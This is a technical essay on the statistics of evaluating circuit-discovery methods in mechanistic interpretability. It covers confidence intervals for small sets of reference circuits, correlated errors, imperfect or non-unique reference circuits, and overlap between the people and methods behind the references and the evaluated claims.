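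*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He describes this cutoff as only loosely based on his simulations, but a reference set of six circuits is well below it if each circuit counts as one item.

When a method makes no false alarms, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on its true false-positive rate, p. The chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and using ln 0.05 ≈ −3 gives p ≈ 3/n. For 30 negatives the limit is 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact calculation. This is a one-sided 95% limit, whereas the two-sided interval in the table ends at 11.6% because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side. To show that the rate is below 1%, an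 evaluator needs about 300 negatives without a false alarm.

The F1 score isn't a simple proportion, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend adding one to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) and using the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. They then draw many sets of probabilities from that distribution and calculate F1 for each. In the earlier example with 20 true positives, 10 false positives and 6 false negatives, F1 is 0.71 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.82.

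### Heads of one circuit are not independent trials

All these intervals assume independent trials, but a method tends to find or miss heads in the same circuit together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if finding one head in a circuit makes the method no more likely to find another, and 1 if the method always finds either all of a circuit's heads or none of them.

When an evaluator pools m heads from each circuit, the variance of the estimated sensitivity is larger than for independent heads by a factor called the design effect:

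design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a reference set has six circuits of 20 heads each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 120 heads carry as much information as 120/6.7, or about 18, independent heads. Adding heads to each circuit would hardly help, because with six circuits and this ρ the effective number cannot exceed 6/0.3 = 20. Twelve circuits of ten heads each also contain 120 heads, but these are equivalent to about 32 independent heads.

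The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and ρ varies widely in other areas. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two language-model benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates, problems from the same template had a ρ of 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the median ρ was only 0.034. Using 0.74 or 0.034 for the six circuits would give very different answers.

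| ρ | Design effect | Independent heads that 120 heads are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.6 | 73 |
| 0.3 (illustration) | 6.7 | 18 |
| 0.74 (GSM-Symbolic) | 15.1 | 8 |

Unequal circuit sizes make the pooled estimate less certain. The six hand-analysed circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected have 143 components, 64 of them in Entity Tracking. The m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total, or 5,553/143 = 38.8. With ρ = 0.3, the 143 components give as much information as about 12 independent ones. Averaging the six circuits' sensitivities would raise the equivalent number to about 17, because each circuit would count equally. Both figures are still too high, since two of the six circuits perform the same task.

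### Resampling by circuit

An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can let the data show how much circuits differ, by resampling whole circuits instead of heads:

1. Draw six circuits from the six with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the heads of each drawn circuit and calculate the pooled sensitivity.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

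Suppose six circuits have 20 heads each, and a method finds 20, 18, 17, 14, 9 and 6 of them. Its overall sensitivity is 84 of 120, or 70%, and the estimated ρ is 0.30. The table shows how much the interval depends on how the circuits are treated. The last row treats the six sensitivities as six observations with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. It uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96 because six values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

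| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating all 120 heads as independent | 61% to 77% |
| Wilson, with 18 effective heads | 47% to 86% |
| Resampling circuits | roughly 49% to 89% |
| Mean of six circuits ± 2.57 × 27/√6 | 41% to 99% |

Resampling is better than ignoring the circuits, but its interval is still too narrow. Six circuits allow only 462 different resamples, and none can include a circuit on which the method does worse than it did on the worst of the six. The procedure also estimates the variance at 5/6 of what it should be and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. If the method found every head in all six circuits, the interval would again have zero width.

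Qiu measured how often this kind of interval contains the true score, using 40 SWE-bench tasks. Nominal 95% intervals from resampling repositories contained it 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. Circuits differ from programming tasks, but results for six circuits would probably be similarly unreliable.

Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On SWE-bench, results from ten other systems were enough to bring coverage to 94–95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. For circuits, we could estimate ρ from other methods' published scores, but if those scores come from the same six circuits, they can't show how a seventh would differ. InterpBench has enough models for a better estimate of ρ, but that estimate may not apply to ordinary language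 models.

Bowyer and colleagues analyze grouped questions with a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall rate. This was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at all sample sizes, but they simulated the data from that same model. With six circuits, the assumed distribution of rates would strongly affect the answer, so an evaluator should try more than one distribution.

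### Comparing two methods on the same few tasks

A comparison of two methods can be more precise than the separate estimate for each if both are tested on the same circuits, because they then have the same easy and hard cases. The evaluator should therefore analyse the difference on each circuit instead of checking whether the two methods' intervals overlap. The simplest analysis is a sign test, which counts the circuits on which each method does better and drops ties. If the methods were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of doing better on any untied circuit.

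| Wins for the better method | Calculation | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 × 1/32 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 | 2 × 1/64 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 × (6 + 1)/64 | 0.22 |

With five tasks, a two-sided sign test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if one method wins on every task. For example, in Conmy and colleagues' comparison with corrupted activations, ACDC had a higher edge AUC than subnetwork probing on all five circuits, which gives p = 0.06. With six tasks, winning on all of them gives p = 0.03, but a single loss raises it to 0.22. A test that uses the size of each difference can be more sensitive, but it needs assumptions about how the differences are distributed. Without them, an exact test that randomly reverses the signs of the differences still can't give a p below 0.03 for six tasks.

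Ties reduce the sample further because a sign test drops them. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had the same error on 11 of the 16 main InterpBench models and differed by at most one edge on the other five. With only five tasks left, a two-sided sign test couldn't have reached 0.05 even if one method had won all of them. Yin and colleagues call the comparison "descriptive, not a significance test" and claim that the methods are comparable, not statistically equivalent. To claim equivalence, an evaluator would first have to say how large a difference matters, then show that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

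Comparing more methods makes it more likely that one will win by chance. Six methods form 15 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0033. To meet that threshold, a method would need at least ten untied tasks, and with only ten it would have to win them all. Seth and colleagues compared six methods on a single task, IOI, so their results can't show how the ranking varies between tasks.

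### Prompts, seeds and settings

A method can also give different results on the same circuit, depending on the choice of prompts and, if the method trains something such as a sparse autoencoder, on the random seed. Averaging over more prompts and seeds reduces both kinds of variation. Results can also vary with hyperparameters, but the evaluator chooses these, so there is no natural distribution to average over. The evaluator should either fix them in advance or report the range of results across reasonable settings.

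Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the spread of edge scores from EAP-IG, the gradient-based method. They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP's faster estimates, it was often larger than the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

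They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resamples of the prompts for each task and model, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (choosing the right verb form). They also tested newly generated datasets.

| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
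| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Across models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 for resampled prompts, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Some overlaps were as low as 0.39, so a sensitivity estimate based on one run could depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of task and model they report for resampling, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this criterion.

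New datasets gave more stable circuits than resamples of one dataset, which is surprising because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data. The two tests may have differed in other ways. On IOI, the circuits found in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% in the test with new datasets. The resampling figures may therefore overstate how much circuits would change with new prompts.

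Changing the settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, varying how edge scores were estimated and averaged and the type of patching. On IOI, one configuration's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit. The circuits had only nine and six edges, so they shared one edge out of 14. Both also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour well. The Greater-Than result is more worrying because two configurations whose circuits had an overlap of 0.086 had almost the same error, about 20%, so the error rate gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

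Running a method more times on the same circuits can't replace testing it on more circuits. Suppose a method's true sensitivity varies between circuits with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and repeated runs on one circuit vary with a standard deviation of 10. With six circuits and one run on each, the standard error of the average is √((25² + 10²)/6) = 11.0 points. Ten runs on each of the six circuits reduce it only to 10.3, while one run on each of 12 circuits reduces it to 7.8. Repeated runs can also be misleading on their own. In Yin and colleagues' results, the errors of all three methods had a standard deviation of zero over three trials on 11 of the 16 main models, although the errors varied a great deal from model to model.

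### How many mechanisms a stated precision needs

The number of mechanisms needed depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The first two rows below are for the share of mechanisms found, counting each as found or missed. The last row is for the average share of a circuit's parts found, and it assumes the standard deviation between circuits is 27 points, as in the example above.

| Quantity | Within 20 points | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
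|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mechanisms found, true value near 50% | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| Share of mechanisms found, true value near 80% | 15 | 61 | 246 |
| Average share of parts found | 10 | 32 | 118 |

These are approximate 95% margins for independent mechanisms. The last row lists fewer mechanisms because a partial score carries more information than a simple found-or-missed result. In the six-circuit example, the method found at least half of the heads in four circuits, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that share of circuits runs from 22% to 96%.

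If a method finds every known mechanism it is tested on, 14 mechanisms are enough to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 80%, 29 that it is above 90%, and 59 that it is above 95%. If it misses one, 46 mechanisms are needed instead of 29 to show that its sensitivity is above 90%.

Comparing two methods also requires more than six tasks. With six untied tasks, a sign test detects a difference only if one method wins all six. If the better method has an 80% chance of winning each untied task, that happens only 26% of the time. With 20 untied tasks, the test would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

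There are too few hand-analysed circuits to meet most of these targets. Testing a method on InterpBench's 86 models could estimate the share of mechanisms it finds to within about 11 percentage points at worst. But that estimate would apply only to small models built to contain known mechanisms, and testing more of them wouldn't show how well the method works on ordinary models.

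## What gaps and errors in the reference set do to the estimates

The confidence intervals above account for the small number of mechanisms, but they are valid only if the reference set is complete and correct. If the lists of known parts have gaps or wrong entries, adding more mechanisms of the same quality just narrows the intervals around the wrong value.

### Real parts missing from the list

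Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, and 100 of them are part of a mechanism. The reference set lists 60 of those 100 and has no wrong entries. A method flags 90 edges, 80 of which belong to the mechanism, so its true sensitivity is 80% (80/100), its precision is 89% (80/90), and its false-positive rate is 1.1% (10/900). The evaluator can see only how many of the 90 flagged edges are on the list, and that number depends on which 60 edges researchers happened to find.

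If an edge's chance of being listed doesn't depend on how easy it is to detect, the method finds 80% of the listed edges and 80% of the unlisted real ones. If researchers found the easy edges first, the method might find 57 of the 60 listed edges but only 23 of the 40 unlisted real ones.

| | True value | Listing unrelated to ease of detection | Easy edges listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed edges found | – | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
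| Unlisted real edges found | – | 32 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Apparent precision | 89% | 53% | 63% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 1.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

If edges are listed regardless of how easy they are to detect, they are a fair sample of the real ones, so the sensitivity estimate is right. The precision estimate is far too low, because 32 of the 42 apparent false positives are real edges. If the easy edges are listed, the precision estimate is still too low, but the sensitivity estimate is too high, because the method misses 17 of the 40 unlisted edges and the evaluator sees none of those misses.

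### Formulas for an imperfect reference

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the resulting biases. Applied to edges, their formulas use five quantities:

- η, the share of all edges that are real (0.1 in the example)
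- Se, the method's true sensitivity (0.8)
- Sp, its true specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate (0.989)
- s₁, the share of real edges on the list (0.6)
- s₀, the share of the other edges that the list correctly leaves out (1)

The share of all edges on the list is L = ηs₁ + (1 − η)(1 − s₀), or 0.06. Assume that among real edges, flagging is independent of listing, and that the same holds among the others. Then

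apparent sensitivity = [η·Se·s₁ + (1 − η)(1 − Sp)(1 − s₀)] / L

apparent specificity = [η(1 − Se)(1 − s₁) + (1 − η)·Sp·s₀] / (1 − L).

Subtracting the true values gives the biases. With J = Se + Sp − 1, which is positive for any method that does better than guessing,

bias in sensitivity = −(1 − η)(1 − s₀)J / L

bias in specificity = −η(1 − s₁)J / (1 − L).

With independent errors, neither measure can come out too high. Wrong entries lower only the sensitivity, and omissions lower only the specificity.

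A few wrong entries in the reference set can make a method's sensitivity look much lower than it is when the mechanism is a small part of the model. Suppose the set also contains 15 edges that aren't in the mechanism. These are 1.7% of the 900 edges outside the mechanism but 20% of the 75 edges in the set. The method correctly leaves out nearly all of them, so its apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%.

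If the method and the list tend to make the same mistakes, both formulas need an extra term. Let ξ be the share of real edges that the method flags and the list contains, minus the share that independence would predict. With the easy edges listed, ξ = 0.57 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.09. Let ε be the same difference for edges outside the mechanism, which is zero if the list has no wrong entries. Apparent sensitivity then rises by

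[ηξ + (1 − η)ε] / L,

and apparent specificity rises by the same numerator divided by 1 − L. In the example, sensitivity rises by 0.1 × 0.09/0.06, or 15 points, which takes it from 80% to 95%.

Subtil and colleagues note that diagnostic tests may err together because they have a similar biological basis or because they detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, many reference lists and many interpretability methods rely on patching, and a component with a large effect is easy to notice either way. The dependence can also be negative, if the method and the list pick up different kinds of component. Suppose the method found only 42 of the 60 listed edges but 38 of the 40 unlisted ones. Its apparent sensitivity would be 70%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

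An imperfect list also distorts the AUC. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, treat the scores in the listed and unlisted groups as mixtures of scores from real cases and others. If π₁ is the share of listed edges that are real and π₀ the share of unlisted edges that are not, and the errors are independent, it follows that

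apparent AUC − 0.5 = (π₁ + π₀ − 1)(true AUC − 0.5).

A true AUC of 0.90 drops only to 0.88 when the list omits 40 of the 100 real edges, because those 40 are a small part of the 940 unlisted edges. Adding the 15 wrong entries lowers it to 0.80. The AUC therefore changes little with omissions that greatly lower estimated precision, but it falls sharply with wrong entries. Independent errors shrink every method's AUC toward 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which method has the highest AUC. Dependent errors can, because one method may miss more of the edges the list omits than another method does.

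### Correcting the apparent precision

If every listed edge is real, apparent precision equals true precision multiplied by the share of the method's real claims that are on the list. When listing is unrelated to ease of detection, that share is the same as the share of all real edges on the list, which gives a simple correction:

true precision = apparent precision / share listed.

In the first case, 53%/0.60 = 89%, which is correct. In the second, 63%/0.60 = 106%, which is impossible. The correction fails because the reference set lists 57 of the method's 80 real claims (71%) but only 60% of all real edges. Dividing by 71% would give the right answer, but the evaluator can't calculate that figure without knowing which of the unlisted claims are real.

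A result above 100% shows that something is wrong, but the mistake is usually hard to notice. If the method had flagged 120 edges instead of 90, still including 80 real ones and 57 listed ones, its apparent precision would be 47.5%. The correction would raise this to a plausible 79%, but the true precision would be 67%.

If the list also has wrong entries, and errors are independent, the correction becomes

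true precision = (apparent precision + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1).

This is the formula for correcting a fallible judge, with the list as the judge of each claim. It needs s₁ and s₀, and an evaluator rarely knows either. In the first case, the corrected precision would be 67% if the list contained 80% of the mechanism, and 107% if it contained 50%. Precision can't exceed 100%, so if the errors really are independent, the list must contain at least 53% of the mechanism.

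### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If the evaluator doesn't know how the errors are related, the counts don't determine a single estimate, but they still rule out some values. Finding the range of values compatible with the data is called partial identification. Obradović (2023) derives the narrowest possible ranges for a diagnostic test's performance when the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known, in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*.

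In the 1,000-edge example, suppose the evaluator knows that the list contains 60% of the real edges and no wrong ones. Then 40 real edges are unlisted. In the first case, 48 of the method's claims were on the list and 42 were not. Those 42 could include anywhere from none to all of the 40 unlisted real edges, so the method found between 48 and 88 real edges. In the second case, 57 claims were on the list and 33 were not, so the method found between 57 and 90.

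| | Listing unrelated to ease of detection | Easy edges listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48% to 88% | 57% to 90% |
| Precision | 53% to 98% | 63% to 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% to 4.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

The apparent sensitivity of 95% in the second case is outside the range of possible true values, because a method that flagged only 90 edges can't have found 95 of the 100 real ones. Sensitivity and precision also rise and fall together, so an evaluator can't combine the lowest sensitivity with the highest precision. If 48 of the 90 flagged edges are real, the method's sensitivity is 48% and its precision is 53%.

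These ranges are wide because the list omits so much and the method makes so many unlisted claims. In this example, the width of the range for real edges found equals the number of unlisted claims or the number of unlisted real edges, whichever is smaller. Medical references are often better, but their errors can still make a test look more sensitive than it is. A widely used rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with a laboratory test. Assuming that the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives no false alarms, Obradović found that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

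An evaluator can narrow a range by making assumptions about how the method's errors relate to the list's. Obradović formalises one such assumption, a "tendency to wrongly agree". For edges, it would mean that the method misses at least half of the real edges that the list misses. This would lower the upper limit on sensitivity to 68% in the first case and 77% in the second. Both limits are below the true value of 80%, because the method actually found 32 of the 40 unlisted edges in the first case and 23 in the second, more than half each time. In the second case, the errors are positively related, but not strongly enough for the assumption to hold. It is safer to assume only that the method finds unlisted real edges no more often than listed ones, which makes the apparent sensitivity an upper limit.

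The evaluator may also know only roughly what the share listed is. If it is between 50% and 80%, the range for sensitivity in the first case widens to 40–88%. The lower limit on precision doesn't depend on the share listed. As long as every listed edge is real, true precision is at least as high as apparent precision, so high apparent precision is good evidence even when the list has large gaps.

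### Faults in actual reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues say their hand-made reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit more important ones. They tested each circuit by running the model with only that circuit's edges intact.

| Reference circuit | Measure | Full model | Listed edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 84% | 72% |
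| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 |

With only its 37 listed edges, the Docstring model on average gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. Adding every possible connection among the eight listed heads raises the logit difference only to −0.62, so the problem isn't just missing connections between those heads. ACDC found a 258-edge circuit that scored 0.58, slightly above the full model. Some of the shortfall may come from replacing everything else with corrupted activations, but the list clearly omits edges that the model uses.

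The Docstring list also shows how gaps and errors affect a score. In one run, ACDC found five of the eight listed heads and one unlisted head, 1.0, giving an apparent sensitivity of 63% and an apparent precision of 83%. But the researchers who compiled the list later added head 1.0 because it improved their circuit's performance. According to Conmy and colleagues, two of the heads that ACDC missed, 0.2 and 0.4, aren't relevant on the Docstring prompts. With these three changes, the list has seven heads, and the same run has a sensitivity of 86% and a precision of 100%. The only listed head that ACDC still misses is 1.2, which the original researchers considered helpful but not essential.

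In the IOI circuit, the components most likely to be missing from a reference set are also hard for automatic methods to find. Negative name movers lower the score for the right answer, so a search for components that raise the score misses them. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC didn't find them at any threshold when it used the logit difference as its metric. Backup name movers show up only in knockout experiments.

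A list compiled without those extra experiments would miss the same components as the method. The run described earlier, in which ACDC found nine heads, has a sensitivity of 35% against the list of 26. Those nine heads seem to have come from classes other than the negative and backup name movers. If so, the same run would score 50% against the 18-head version of the list that Haklay and colleagues used, which leaves out the backup heads. The score would rise by 15 points only because the shorter list omits heads that ACDC also missed.

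### Conflicting accounts of one mechanism

A list can name the right components and still describe them wrongly, as with the doubtful "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M. A more serious case is the dispute over how networks perform group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third, such as carrying out one reordering of a set of objects after another. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of the mechanism, and both studies had passed peer review. The two accounts could not be compared directly because the experimental methods differed. Wu and colleagues (2025) later brought them into one framework and concluded that each was partly correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that the field needs a better system for checking its claims.

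An evaluator who had built a reference set from either of the first two studies would have marked a method wrong for giving the other study's explanation. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the evaluator would have applied the same mistaken description to all of them. The formulas above require an accurate value for the share of reference entries that are correct, but neither group of researchers had reason to think that their entry was only half right.

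When experts disagree about a mechanism, an evaluator can score claims against each account and report the results separately. The disagreement may affect claims about which components belong to the mechanism less than claims about what those components do, since two researchers can agree that a component matters but disagree about what it computes.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

We have assumed so far that one correct list exists, even if nobody has it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

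They then interpreted each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation counted as valid if each neuron's activations were consistent with its assigned gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, or about 536 each. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also gave many answers. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network. All 159 passed a perfect interchange test, in which changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the neurons that supposedly carry it out.

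As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. These counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits to save time.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit that works when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%, but both gave the right name every time. If the first were the reference, the second would have an apparent sensitivity of 8% and a precision of 7%, compared with a precision of nearly 4% for edges picked at random. The faithful CircuitKIT circuit that had no canonical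 IOI heads among its top 15 components may be a milder case of this problem.

Chen and colleagues say backup heads don't explain this result, because backups are largely inactive until someone disables the main heads, whereas each of these circuits can do the task alone. As they extracted more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good alternatives after forbidding any one of them.

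The whole model may not rely on both circuits. Chen and colleagues also tested the model with only the first circuit's edges removed. This left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. So the second circuit can do the task on its own, but most of it isn't enough when the edges outside both circuits are active. The 96 edges that the circuits share may be essential in the full model, or the edges outside both circuits may interfere. A search through a very large number of subgraphs can also find a path that produces the right answer but that the model hardly uses. The results show that passing the usual tests doesn't identify a unique circuit, which is weaker than showing that the model normally uses many.

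### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the usual tests are too weak, and that better interventions would rule out most of the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only B can't explain. The same experiment on B rules out A alone, so the correct circuit contains both. By this standard, an evaluator is justified in assigning 50% sensitivity to a method such as ACDC that keeps only one of two redundant heads.

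Adding interventions can only reduce the number of acceptable explanations, but more than one may remain, and researchers have to agree on which interventions count. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring small circuits didn't narrow the explanations to one either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an alternative. Faithfulness scores are also unreliable for choosing between circuits, since they sometimes rank the worse of two higher.

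Another reply is that the circuits differ only superficially. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits had different edges, but those extracted with one group of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a discovery method draws one circuit from a class of equivalent ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies how circuit claims change when analysts make different reasonable choices. It treats this suggestion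 as the strongest objection to its design, because a changed claim might only mean that the method drew a different circuit from the same class.

This reply works for small changes to the input, but perhaps not for larger ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for different variants of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs (32%) was each circuit faithful on the other's variant. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant. A reference circuit may therefore be correct for one set of prompts and wrong for another, so the evaluator should run the method on the prompts used to build the reference.

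Agreement between circuits can also be weak evidence that a method has found what is specific to a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but knocking out one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as the task it came from. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, so a method could score well against many references just by flagging those MLPs every time. To detect this, the evaluator can check whether the method's claims score much lower against the circuit for an unrelated task.

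The XOR results also may not apply to large models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the number stopped falling at about four gates. A language model does far more than four things, so it may have less room for spare circuits. But it is also much larger, which gives it more room, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

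They also consider a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. For instance, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. On this view, low overlap with a reference circuit isn't an error in itself.

### Scoring against more than one circuit

An evaluator who accepts several circuits as correct could compare a method's claims with whichever circuit matches them best. This is fair to a method that finds a legitimate alternative, but it also makes lucky matches more likely, especially with dozens of acceptable circuits. The evaluator could estimate how much of the result is luck by scoring random claims of the same size in the same way.

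A stricter rule counts an edge as positive only if every acceptable circuit contains it, and as negative only if none does. Applied to the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues report, this rule would give 96 positives, roughly 30,000 negatives and 2,255 unscored edges. The false-positive rate would still be estimated from many edges, but sensitivity from only 96, and that number would fall with each new circuit. If it reached zero, sensitivity to individual edges would be undefined for that behaviour, and the evaluator would have to judge a claimed circuit by how well it predicts the results of new interventions.

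## Reference sets that share people, methods or memory with the claims

A method can score well because it makes the same mistakes as the reference set. This inflates the score most when the set has wrong entries as well as gaps. Suppose the reference set in the 1,000-edge example lists 60 of the 100 real edges and 20 edges that aren't part of the mechanism. A method flags 80 real edges and 20 others, so its true sensitivity and precision are both 80%. It should flag about 48 of the 60 listed real edges and hardly any of the 20 wrong entries if its errors are unrelated to the list's, but it might flag 57 and 16 if they are similar.

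| | True value | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed edges found | – | 48 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 91% |
| Apparent precision | 80% | 48% | 73% |

When the reference set shares the method's errors, the evaluator counts 16 of the method's 20 mistakes as successes. The 27 claims missing from the reference set look like false positives, but 23 of them are real. Testing only those 27 would make the estimate worse, because crediting the 23 real ones raises the apparent precision to 96% while the 16 shared mistakes still count as successes.

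Shared errors can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second method finds 90 of the real edges, 54 of which are in the reference set, and flags nothing else. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true precision is 100%, but against the reference set they appear to be 68% and 60%, so the first method looks better on both measures.

This kind of agreement can arise when the same technique produced both the reference and the claims, or when the same people worked on both. It can also arise when someone adjusted the method until it recovered the known circuit, or when the method uses a language model that has memorized the published answer.

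### The same technique on both sides

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. Like those experiments, ACDC works backwards from the output, and for IOI and Docstring it used types of corrupted prompt from the original studies. Its agreement with the manual circuits is good evidence that it automates the procedure correctly. It is weaker evidence that the circuits are right, because both methods would miss any part that this kind of patching can't detect.

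The compiled programs are a partial check, because their reference circuits come from the compiler, not patching. With corrupted activations, ACDC's edge AUC was between 0.85 and 0.98 on the three manual circuits, but only 0.68 and 0.20 on the two compiled ones. Errors shared by ACDC and the manual circuits would produce this pattern. But two tiny programs are little evidence, and their artificial weights could have caused the poor results.

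### The same people on both sides

Two of the ACDC study's five authors had helped work out circuits that the study used as references. Its acknowledgements list several of their former co-authors for comments or conversations.

| Reference | Authors | Also an ACDC author | Thanked in the ACDC study |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Wang, Variengien, Conmy, Shlegeris, Steinhardt | Conmy | Variengien, Shlegeris, Steinhardt |
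| Docstring | Heimersheim, Janiak | Heimersheim | Janiak |
| Greater-Than | Hanna, Liu, Variengien | None | Variengien |
| Compiled programs | Lindner, Kramár, Rahtz, McGrath, Mikulik | None | None |

This overlap is common in a small field and doesn't suggest misconduct. The risk is that the same people choose the tasks, turn written descriptions into lists of edges, and decide the doubtful cases. The three corrections to the Docstring list described earlier (removing heads 0.2 and 0.4 and adding 1.0) all favour ACDC. All three may be right, but they concern heads where ACDC and the list disagreed. If an evaluator looks for mistakes in the list only where the method disagrees with it, corrections can only raise the method's score.

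The overlap also helps, because the people who worked out a circuit know what their description means. Heimersheim, for example, was well placed to say which untested connections the Docstring researchers had in mind. Their analysis had also found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at different token positions, which ACDC's output couldn't have shown because its graph didn't separate positions. An outsider encoding the circuit might have missed this problem.

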